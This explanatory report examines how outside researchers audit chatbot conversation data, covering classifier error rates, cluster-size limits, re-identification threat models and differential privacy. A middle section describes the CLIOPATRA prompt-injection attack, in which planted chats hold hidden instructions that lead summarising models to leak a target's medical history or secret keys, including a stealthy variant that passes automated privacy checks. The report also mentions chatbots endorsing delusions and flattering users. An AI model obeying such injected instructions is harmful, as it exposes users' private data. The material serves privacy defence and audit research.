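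The team then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers spread across the categories. They used normalised entropy, which is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are equally common. Most facets scored well. The facet for the stakes of a task, for example, scored 0.75. A high score rules out a facet that gives nearly every conversation the same label. But a model that chose labels at random would score close to 1, so the measure does not test whether the labels are right.

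Some of Stanford's results may still depend heavily on wording. Claude had to choose "human leads, AI assists" if the AI needed human input to complete the task successfully. That is true of almost any chatbot conversation longer than one request, so the 72% may overstate how often people were in charge. The politeness facet had no "not applicable" option, and its definitions of "blunt" and "neutral" overlap, since both cover messages without polite phrases. Claude classified 81.5% of users as blunt and 11.6% as neutral. A slightly different definition could probably have moved a large part of the sample from one category to the other.

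Anthropic also warns the groups about questions that force an answer. If Claude is asked what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, it will report something for all of them, however minor. With the facet "Which false belief did the assistant encourage?", it would therefore report a delusion in every conversation. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

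The descriptions also lean towards the worst interpretation. Anthropic also uses the tool to look for misuse, so the prompts that produce the descriptions are written to slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreeing with the user can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". This is a particular problem for the delusion audit, because a cluster called "uncritical validation of users' beliefs" might consist mainly of conversations with people whose beliefs were true.

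Cluster sizes are also unstable. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, because Claude words its answers differently each time and k-means draws boundaries through a continuous spread of meanings. A run can split one behaviour across three clusters or combine three rare behaviours into one. Each conversation also gets only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to see what those categories contain.

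Anthropic warns that the 2024 accuracy tests covered only the topics of conversations, and that nobody should cite the figures in support of Claude's judgements about a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Oxford's study and the delusion audit depend on those judgements. A model from the same family as the one being audited may also share the fault it is checking for. If Claude endorsed a theory because it seemed plausible, another Claude model reading the transcript may rate it as plausible too.

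The obvious remedy is to read some of the records. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from METR's own staff. The researcher worried that the software had mistaken machine-written messages for human ones, so they read 100 messages from the most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. METR could not make this kind of check in the pilot, because it could not read any of the roughly 250,000 conversations it studied.

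### Correcting a count for the model's mistakes

An auditor who knows how often a classifier errs can correct its count. Suppose that Claude really does endorse a delusion in 0.1% of conversations. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of real cases, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the rest. A sample of 250,000 contains 250 real cases and 249,750 other conversations. The classifier flags

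$$250 \times 0.90 = 225 \text{ real cases}, \qquad 249{,}750 \times 0.01 \approx 2{,}500 \text{ false alarms}.$$

The apparent rate is 1.089%, nearly 11 times the true one, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are real cases. Overall accuracy would hide the problem, because this classifier is right about 99% of the time. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

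To make the correction, let $p$ be the true rate, $q$ the flagged rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Then

$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With the numbers above,

$$p = \frac{0.01089 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00089}{0.89} = 0.001,$$

which recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

This works only if $s$ and $c$ come from conversations that people have labelled, because the flagged count alone cannot separate real cases from false alarms. And the answer is extremely sensitive to $c$. If the auditor believes that the specificity is 99.1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, more than twice the truth. At 98.9% it is below zero. Pinning the specificity down to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled conversations without the behaviour:

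$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.001^2} \approx 38{,}000.$$

Researchers could label conversations from WildChat, but the false-alarm rate they measure there may differ from the rate on Claude's traffic. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough to make the estimate unusable.

Labelling a random sample of the conversations that the classifier flagged takes far less reading and doesn't require knowing the classifier's specificity. If someone reads 500 of the 2,700 or so flagged conversations, they should find about 41 real cases, which puts the total among all the flagged conversations at roughly 160 to 290.

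The missed cases are harder to count. There are 25 of them among some 247,000 unflagged conversations, so reading at random would almost never find one. The auditor can instead run the classifier on transcripts already known to contain the behaviour, such as donated ones. If it catches 90 out of 100, its sensitivity is probably between 83% and 94%. Donated cases may be unusually blatant, though, and the classifier would then miss more cases in the surveyed conversations than this test suggests.

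Reading 500 private conversations is an intrusion, but a much smaller one than handing over the sample. Anthropic's reviewers read 200 conversations for the 2024 tests. The pilot did not include such a review of real traffic, so the outside groups could not use one to correct their counts.

Comparisons between groups or model versions are more reliable than absolute rates because the same false alarms occur in both and cancel out. But false alarms also make real changes look small. If the true rate doubles to 0.2%, the flagged rate rises only from 1.089% to 1.178%. The flagged rate would rise about as much if a new model version's style raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, even if the model endorsed delusions just as often as before.

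### Behaviours too rare to appear

The rule against small clusters also limits what an auditor can find. Anthropic does not publish its minimums, so take 50 conversations as an illustration. In a sample of 250,000,

$$\frac{50}{250{,}000} = \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.02\%,$$

and a behaviour rarer than this will usually be missing from the results. At exactly one in 5,000, chance puts the count below 50 in about half of all samples. For a 95% chance of reaching 50, the behaviour has to occur in about one conversation in 4,000.

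Unstable clustering can also hide more common behaviours. If k-means splits 120 cases evenly into three clusters, each has only 40, and all three are below the minimum size. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters, so the cases may still be in the results, but under a broader description that does not mention them.

The minimum number of accounts could matter even more for delusions, because a few people can produce many of the relevant conversations. Sixty conversations from eight people would meet a minimum of 50 conversations but not a minimum of 50 accounts.

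False alarms can push a category above the tool's reporting minimum when accurate classification would leave it below. If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, a perfect classifier finds 25 cases in a sample of 250,000, too few for the tool to report the category. The classifier with 99% specificity flags about 2,500 conversations, easily enough for the category to appear in the results, although 99% of them are false alarms.

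A larger sample would help, since with a million conversations the same minimum corresponds to one in 20,000. Screening also helps, because the developer can run a yes-or-no question over much more traffic and then cluster only the conversations that pass. Tamkin and colleagues did this to monitor the 2024 US elections. When a facet has fixed categories, researchers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtracting the published counts from the total.

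The limits will probably tighten, however. After privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. If the minimum rises tenfold, to 500, behaviours rarer than one in 500 would no longer show up in a sample of 250,000.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes when it runs the tool to look for misuse, and that a few authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic can therefore see rare behaviours that the version for outside researchers leaves out. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

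### Who chooses what comes out

Other developers have studied their own traffic, usually to answer their own questions. Tamkin and colleagues cite an analysis that sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 kinds of use, and a study of bias in ChatGPT that identified 66 common uses in 10,000 conversations. OpenAI's figures on users with signs of psychosis, and its simulation of how new models would behave after release, also relied on private records, and in each of these cases the company decided what to publish.

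Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage data, which discourages companies from publishing it even when publication would be in the public interest. They also cite calls from civil society to give researchers more access.

The pilot partly answers this complaint. Outsiders chose the questions, their contracts protected their right to publish, and Anthropic released the same aggregates to everyone, so others can check the groups' arithmetic or reach different conclusions. But Anthropic selected the groups and might not have invited a less trusted critic. It also drew the samples, ran the tool and had the final say on which clusters to share.

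METR's study may allow a more direct check, because it overlaps with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an in-house analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If the two disagree, readers will have reason to examine how each team phrased its questions. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams relied on Anthropic's tools and data.

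## Testing whether published summaries expose users

The summaries Anthropic released from the pilot contain no conversations, but someone who knows a user might still recognise them in a description or infer something about them from the counts. This risk depends on who is looking, so a test needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker wants, what they already know, how far they can influence the data, and what would count as success.

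### What to assume about the attacker

Anthropic's threat model covers attackers who want to link a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, attribute a fact to the members of a small group, or uncover an organisation's private plans. It excludes facts about large groups, since learning that some Claude users are job hunting doesn't expose any particular person. It also excludes findings that would only embarrass Anthropic. Auditors should insist on that exclusion, because otherwise a developer could withhold an unwelcome result on privacy grounds.

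Anthropic checks each release against three criteria from the European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Data passes if it contains no combination of attributes unique to one person (no isolation), nobody can match it to information about the same person elsewhere (no linkage), and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from it (no inference). Suppose the delusion audit published a description mentioning a retired beekeeper who believed weather forecasts were addressed to him. The description would isolate one man. If he had posted the same theory on a forum under his own name, a reader could link the two and infer that he had discussed it with a chatbot.

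Aggregate figures can also expose individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. To check whether an inference is a breach, the EDPB suggests producing the output again without the person's record. If a reader could draw the same conclusion from the second version, it comes from general patterns rather than that person's data, and is not a breach. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee based on this comparison.

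Anthropic bases its attacker's knowledge on the "motivated intruder" defined by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public records and questions people who know the target. Its examples include journalists, stalkers and estranged partners. Anthropic also gives its attacker the most capable AI models, but limits their other knowledge to what "a member of the public could reasonably obtain". That is narrower than the ICO's standard, which also covers what relatives and colleagues know. The difference matters when a summary describes a user's delusion, because the person most likely to recognise it is a wife or brother who has heard about it repeatedly.

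Attackers may also be able to influence the data, because anyone with an account can add conversations to the traffic the developer samples from. Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much this matters.

According to the EDPB, an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker has to know which person. A method that gets one employee's salary right has not identified anyone if the attacker cannot tell whose salary it is. Anthropic says that narrowing a cluster to twenty real people may be harmful if the cluster is about ending a relationship, but much less so if it is about swimming.

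### Searching for planted strings

The simplest test is to plant recognisable strings in the data and search the summaries for them. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics, adding "canaries" such as invented email addresses and phone numbers at a rate of 60%. The software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one. No canaries leaked after Mehta withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removed anything from the summaries that looked like an email address, phone number or postcode.

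This zero is less reassuring than it looks because the redaction rules also covered canary-like strings, which are exactly what the test looked for. The test also counts only exact matches, so a description of the beekeeper that left out his name would pass. Quoting users is close to a worst case, whereas Anthropic's tool paraphrases each conversation and then summarises the paraphrases. A canary test is still worth running before every release because it takes little effort and any hit is a definite leak.

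### The Imperial College test

For the pilot, Anthropic gave its clusters and threat model to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. They did not re-identify any users or find any violation of the threat model.

The testers did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same tool, phrases from its design can appear in the cluster's description. The link exposed nobody, because so many unrelated people use the project, but it shows that distinctive wording can survive summarising and human review. Besides raising the minimum cluster size, Anthropic plans to change how Claude writes the descriptions and to run the testers' linking method on future releases itself.

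The testers received finished clusters made from conversations Anthropic had already sampled, so they could test what a reader can learn from the release, but not what someone could have done by planting conversations beforehand.

### An attacker who plants conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that second kind of attacker on a local copy of Anthropic's tool. The targets were 100 medical chats written by Claude, each giving a person's age, gender, symptoms and an illness from their medical history. The attacker knows the age, the gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the illness. Each run mixed one target chat and the attacker's chats into 1,000 real conversations from WildChat.

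The attack exploits the minimum cluster size, which is supposed to protect users. The attacker writes chats that resemble the target's so that the algorithm groups them together. These chats contain hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries, a technique called prompt injection. If the minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49, so the cluster appears only if the target's chat joins it. The hidden instructions push the model to include the medical history from the target's chat in the summary.

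| Models running the tool | Target joined the planted cluster | Illness correct, using a text search | Illness correct, using a language model | Attacker found a match and answered | Share of those answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 100% |

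Guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone, without seeing any summaries, gave the right illness 22% of the time.

The paper's abstract reports that the attack extracts the medical history in up to 65% of cases, although the table has figures of 71% and 81%. Those higher figures include lucky guesses, because an attacker who finds nothing useful in the summaries guesses. The 65% covers only the targets for which the attacker found a matching summary and gave an answer, and 64 of those 65 answers were right. Under the EDPB's test, these successes are more worrying than lucky guesses because the attacker knows when to trust the answer. But the 65% is for Qwen, and Anthropic wrote the tool's prompts for Claude, for which the equivalent figure is 17%.

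Attackers who know more do better. With five known symptoms and a new set of target chats, the attacker could answer confidently for 77% of targets on Qwen and 26% on Claude. Larger datasets make the attack harder because the tool divides them into more clusters, so the planted chats are less likely to land in the target's cluster. On Claude, the share of targets fell from 26% to 8% with 10,000 chats and to 2% with 100,000. The 2% figure is based on only two targets out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

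When Annamalai and colleagues ran the tool's automatic privacy check on 163 descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted an illness, it flagged none of them. It gave 57.7% of them the best possible score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that the ages and symptoms were common. Those details were harmless individually, but the attacker could combine them to find the target.

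Human reviewers might miss the leak too. In a stealthier version, the planted instructions made the published description look like an ordinary request on another subject. On Claude, only 14.6% of these descriptions mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, compared with all of them in the earlier version, yet the share of confident answers fell only from 26% to 25%. The study did not test the descriptions on human reviewers.

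The researchers also tried 100 coding chats that each contained a secret access key. The attacker recovered the key from 56 of them. In the other 44, the model that first summarised the chat had left the key out. This suggests that the first summary is the most important defence, because the later defences stopped none of the keys that got past it. The Claude version of the experiment used Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, for that first step. A newer model might leave out more or be harder to trick.

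### Is planting practical?

Anthropic considers this attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the sampling window only after a study, so attackers would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. Even if attackers timed it well, random sampling would leave out most of the planted conversations, and the rest would still have to form a cluster and pass automated and human review.

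Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving researchers access and publishing the results create the means and the motive. A researcher, or someone they know, could learn the design of a study in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers an outsider who plants conversations and a malicious researcher who manipulates the study design, but not a researcher who plants conversations. The pilot's partnerships began in February and the sampled conversations date from April and May, so the researchers may well have known their questions before the sampling period began.

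They also argue that planting already happens on a huge scale, citing Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to a news report carried by WDEZ, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges, peaking at nearly three million a day, to operators linked to Alibaba, who allegedly used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. This shows that someone can send that much traffic, but the pilot excluded API customers, so the example supports the argument only if those were consumer accounts.

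In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, took a position between the two. He allowed that the tool might not need formal guarantees in practice, because Anthropic sampled the conversations and did not share the results publicly. But he objected that the 2024 paper presented the design as private in itself, without relying on either fact. Anthropic has since published the pilot's results, so only the first reason still applies.

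The chance of exposing a particular person is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{sampled}) \times P(\text{exposed} \mid \text{sampled}) \times P(\text{passes review} \mid \text{exposed})$$

CLIOPATRA measures only the middle one, since the target's chat was always in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. The attacker would need to send about 19,600 conversations to get 49 planted ones into the sample, which an operation with thousands of accounts could easily do. But the attacker cannot affect whether Anthropic samples the target's chat. If someone mentioned an illness in one conversation, the chance that it is sampled is 0.25%. Multiplying that by the 2% exposure rate gives a one in 20,000 chance of exposure, even if the reviewers notice nothing.

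Someone who had 200 such conversations is in a different position. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{400}\right)^{200} \approx 39\%,$$

which brings the overall chance to about one in 130. On these made-up numbers, Anthropic is right about occasional users, but its argument is much weaker for people who confide in a chatbot for months, and they are the ones a delusion audit is about.

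Anthropic could largely settle the dispute. Disclosing what fraction of traffic it samples would establish the first probability. To measure the other two, it could let an outside team plant chats and invented targets directly in a sample of 250,000, run the current tool on it, and pass the results to reviewers who do not know about the test. The team should run the test both with and without knowing the study's questions, because the two sides disagree mainly about the insider. If the exposure rate stays near 2% and the reviewers miss most of the leaks, the critics are right. If almost nothing gets through even for the insider, Anthropic's confidence is justified.

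### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Annamalai and colleagues recount that an earlier team attacked a version of Anthropic's tool and mostly failed. That team tested whether an attacker who knew every other chat in the data could tell if a particular chat was included. The attacker in CLIOPATRA knew far less but could plant conversations, and succeeded. The earlier failure was therefore little evidence of how an attacker with different abilities would do.

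Attackers also have more time than testers. The Imperial College team had two weeks with the pilot data, whereas anyone who downloaded it can try again with next year's models. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identifying people. Repeating the test each year would help with future releases, but the ICO warns that it is almost impossible to retract data after a public release.

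### What stricter filtering costs the auditor

Raising the minimum cluster size makes planting harder in two ways. With a minimum of 500 and the same sampling rate, the attacker would need to plant about 200,000 conversations. Claude also reads only 50 answers from inside each cluster before describing it, so it would read the target's answer only about one time in ten.

But a high minimum can also hide what the auditor is looking for. The programmer Simon Willison transcribed an earlier video about the tool in which the stated goal was at least 1,000 users per cluster. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, a sample of 250,000 conversations from different people would include 175 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a 1,000-user minimum would remove the whole group from the results.

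The losses fall mostly on unusual topics. In CanaryBench, the minimum of 25 removed 22 of the 54 clusters, or 41%. Those clusters held only 136 of the 1,835 canaries, which suggests they contained about 7% of the conversations. This would make little difference to an auditor studying common uses, but one looking for rare harms could lose most of the evidence.

Vaguer descriptions can also be less useful to auditors. Removing illnesses and ages would have stopped the attacker in CLIOPATRA, but it could also reduce "told people with bipolar disorder to stop their medication" to "gave health advice". Distinctive phrases can also be evidence. If a chatbot gives hundreds of users the same strange title or mission, the auditor needs to see the wording to realise it came from the chatbot.

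Another option is to publish only counts in fixed categories. Annamalai and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that sorts chats under predefined labels and releases only results covering at least 100 users. They think an attacker would be unlikely to extract free-form secrets from it, although planted chats could push a small category over that minimum. For the delusion audit, this would mean a yes-or-no question and a count, so the auditor would have no descriptions that might reveal that the classifier was flagging people whose beliefs were true.

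## Publishing counts with differential privacy

The attack with planted conversations worked because a single extra conversation could make a cluster appear. Exact counts have a similar weakness, since someone who knows of 99 cases can tell whether another conversation was counted by checking whether the total is 99 or 100. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a developer publishes. The developer meets this limit by adding random noise, and the limit holds whatever an attacker knows or has planted.

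### What the definition guarantees

Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. Let $M$ be the procedure, including its random noise, that turns a dataset into a published result. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

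The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. If $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no result can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. An attacker who started with even odds that the conversation was in the data could end up at most 73% sure. A budget of 0.1 would limit the attacker to 52%, but a budget of 10 would allow up to 99.995%, which is hardly any protection.

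The number $\delta$ (delta) allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that gave every conversation a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in full would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, but on a million conversations it would have a 63% chance of exposing at least one.

The guarantee also covers anything people later compute from the published result without going back to the data. This property, called post-processing, means a developer can have a language model write a report from noisy counts without using more of the privacy budget.

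### How much noise a count needs

The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. Let $\Delta$ be the most that one record can change the count. The developer adds a random number $x$ drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

$$\frac{1}{2b} e^{-|x|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Neighbouring datasets have counts at most $\Delta$ apart, so with noise of scale $b$, the probability of publishing any particular number differs between them by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$. The noise is larger than $t$, in either direction, with probability $e^{-t/b}$. Setting this to 5% gives $t = b \ln 20 \approx 3b$, so the 95% noise range is about $\pm 3b$.

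Suppose a chatbot encouraged a delusion in 100 of a million conversations, and the developer publishes the count with $\varepsilon = 1$. One conversation changes the count by at most one, so $b = 1$ and the 95% range is about ±3. The auditor would probably see a figure between 97 and 103.

This error is small compared with the others in such an audit. If the million conversations are a random sample from a larger set, sampling error adds about ±20 to the count. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would add about 10,000 false cases, which differential privacy does not correct.

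### Protecting a conversation or a person

The ±3 comes from protecting each conversation separately. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ applies once per conversation, so a user with 50 conversations has an effective privacy budget of 50, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

To protect users, the developer treats all of one person's data as the single record that might be added or removed. It must also cap each person's contribution, because otherwise one very active user could change the count by any amount. If each person can contribute up to 50 conversations, $\Delta = 50$ and the noise range is about ±150. With a true count of 100, the published figure could be 230 or −20, so the auditor could not tell 100 cases from none.

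Auditors can often avoid this by counting people instead. Each person can change the number of users with at least one such conversation by at most one, so the range is ±3 again, now with full protection for users. If the 100 conversations came from 12 people, the published figure would probably be between 9 and 15. The auditor would no longer learn how many such conversations each person had, which matters if the harm comes from repetition. As a compromise, a lower cap of five cases per person would reduce the noise to ±15, but then at most 60 of the 100 cases would be counted.

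### Sharing the budget between questions

When a developer publishes several results from the same records, the budgets for those results add up. An auditor with 200 questions and a total budget of 1 can give each question only $\varepsilon = 1/200$. Even if the developer protects only single conversations, $b$ is then 200 and each count has a range of about ±600.

| Protected | Counts sharing a budget of 1 | 95% noise range | What a published figure of 100 would tell the auditor |
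|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | ±3 | There were 97 to 103 cases, or about 1 in 10,000 |
| One user, with up to 50 conversations | 1 | ±150 | There were fewer than 250 cases (1 in 4,000), and perhaps none |
| One conversation | 200 | ±600 | There were fewer than 700 cases (1 in 1,400), and perhaps none |
| One user, with up to 50 conversations | 200 | ±30,000 | The rate was below about 3%, and perhaps zero |

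Noise distorts findings about common behaviour much less, relative to the count. If the chatbot flattered users in 1% of conversations, the true count would be 10,000, and with noise of ±600 the published rate would still be between 0.94% and 1.06%. With the same noise, a count of 100 would be useful only as an upper limit.

Simple addition is also a pessimistic way to account for many questions. A common alternative is to add Gaussian noise to all the counts at once, for which Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, gives a standard formula for the standard deviation:

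$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta_2 \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_2$ is the furthest one conversation can move the whole list of counts, which is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ if one conversation can change each of the 200 counts by one. With $\delta$ at one in a billion and $\varepsilon$ just under 1, the range for each count is about ±180 instead of ±600, which is still too wide to distinguish 100 cases from none.

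Counts of separate groups of records do not have to share a budget. Each conversation comes from one age group, so the developer can publish a count for every age group with noise of ±3. Monthly reports work the same way if the developer protects conversations, because each month's conversations are new. If it protects users, the monthly budgets add up because many of the same people come back every month, so twelve reports with a budget of 1 each use a total of 12.

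Follow-up questions are harder to answer. After learning of about 100 cases, an auditor would want to know how many users had memory switched on, or which model version they were using. If the first count used the whole budget, the developer can't answer from the same records without breaking its guarantee. An auditor could instead use half the budget for the main count, which gives ±6, and set aside a tenth for each of five later questions, which gives ±30. The developer could also draw a fresh sample of conversations for these questions. With user-level protection, this helps only if the new sample comes from different users.

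### How Urania finds topics privately

Auditors can only count what they already know to look for. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research system that also looks for topics nobody specified, as Anthropic's tool does, but applies differential privacy to the whole process.

In Urania, a language model summarises each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into an embedding. A private version of k-means then finds cluster centres. The system does not publish which conversation belongs to which centre, because doing so would break the privacy guarantee. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips any cluster whose noisy size is below a threshold.

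The system samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent words. Another model writes the cluster's name and description from those words alone, so an instruction planted in a conversation cannot make it copy somebody's medical history into the description.

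An empty cluster can pass the size threshold by chance. The system then gives it random keywords, so a cluster's description does not prove that anyone had such a conversation.

Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the budget for clustering, $\varepsilon_{\text{size}}$ the budget for cluster sizes and $\varepsilon_{\text{hist}}$ the budget for keyword counts. The privacy theorem says that Urania satisfies

$$(\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_{\text{hist}} + \varepsilon_{\text{size}},\ \delta_c)\text{-differential privacy},$$

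where $\delta_c$ comes from the clustering step. The three budgets add up because these steps use the same conversations. The keyword counts need only one budget between them, however many clusters there are, because each conversation is in one cluster. Writing the descriptions is post-processing and costs nothing. If the keyword list also comes from private conversations, making it requires a further budget.

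### What Urania loses

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified, non-private imitation of Anthropic's tool. Topic coverage in the table below is the share of the non-private version's topics that Urania also found. The total privacy budget includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | Clustering budget | Keyword-count budget | Total budget | Topic coverage |
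|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the "high privacy" setting lets one conversation make a result about 150 times as likely, and at that setting the system missed 92% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 with very low privacy to 300 with high privacy. Between the "very low" and "low" settings, the number fell by only 11%, but coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering drops certain kinds of conversation entirely, though they could not tell which. For an auditor looking for an unusual harm, this is a bigger concern than the average loss.

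A language model judge still preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that they are useful, because when a model scored each kind separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private summary was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that words such as "Russian" may not be on the keyword list.

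The same could happen to "delusion". To build the list privately, the system takes a few keywords from each conversation, adds noise to each word's count, and keeps only words whose noisy count is above a threshold. With five words per conversation, a privacy budget of 1 and a $\delta$ of one in a billion, the threshold is 101. If a model tagged all 100 bad conversations with "delusion", the word would have about a 37% chance of passing. If it tagged half of them "delusion" and the other half "paranoia", each word's chance would be about one in 60,000. A model then cuts the several thousand surviving words to about 200, with instructions to prefer common ones, so either word would probably be cut even if it passed the threshold.

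Auditors can prevent this for harms they already have in mind by adding words such as "delusion" to the list before anyone processes the conversations, which uses no privacy budget. But if the chatbot has started telling people to stop taking their medication and no word on the list describes that, the behaviour will be filed under a vague term like "health advice".

The evidence that Urania reduces leakage in practice is thin. Liu and colleagues made 100 synthetic conversations, one of them sensitive, and ran Urania and a non-private version 200 times each, including the sensitive conversation in half the runs. They then tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private version, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. With 200 runs, chance alone could move either score by about 0.08, so the two versions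 may leak equally. The test also used a total privacy budget of 21, which would allow one conversation to make a result about a billion times as likely. If the budget is small, the theorem is a much better reason to trust Urania than this experiment.

The theorem's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than to each user. With the "high privacy" budget of 5, a user with 50 conversations has an effective budget of 250. Liu and colleagues leave protection for users as an open problem.

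### Urania on real traffic

Google has since used Urania on its own chatbot. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people had created or edited images. No researcher looked at an image or a prompt. The study describes about 800 clusters and gives the share of conversations with features such as a request to remove an object. In the clusters about social media and viral trends, users asked for people in the picture in nearly 80% of conversations.

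The total budget was at most 0.04 per conversation, far below anything in the original tests. Random sampling helps to explain how useful results are possible with so little. If each conversation has a probability $q$ of being in the sample, and nobody outside knows which ones are, an analysis with budget $\varepsilon$ has an effective budget of only

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\right).$$

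With a 1% sample, for example, an analysis with a budget of 1.6 has an effective budget of 0.039. This is small enough to give even users some protection. Someone with 50 conversations would have an effective budget of at most 2, so their conversations could make a result at most about seven times as likely.

The study has a more basic limit for an audit, because it measured what people asked for and not what Gemini produced. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not check the classifications by reading conversations, and that the added noise rules out precise comparisons of the prompts' language. They treat the results as showing directions and rough rankings. Because the data contained no information about users, they could not tell whether someone repeated a request. They also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations as an extra precaution.

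### Successors that start from the question

In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) replace Urania's clustering step, which they blame for the rapid decline in its results at small privacy budgets. A language model instead proposes topics from the noisy keyword counts, then sorts the documents into those topics. Human raters and model judges preferred the results, which declined more gradually at small budgets. But when the noise removes every keyword, the model proposes topics from general knowledge. An auditor might then see plausible topics that did not come from the conversations, so the noisy count beside each topic matters more than its name. Processing a dataset of over a million short requests cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

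Auditors benefit more from knowing how many of their questions a private release can answer. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIP* by giving an AI agent only the released material and asking it factual questions about the conversations. On WildChat, the agent answered 6% to 7% of questions correctly from Urania's output and 53% to 63% from SHIP's. SHIP was built for this task. It takes the analysts' questions in advance, works out which attributes of a conversation they depend on, and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. The reference answers had the same three-level structure as SHIP's categories, which may have helped it.

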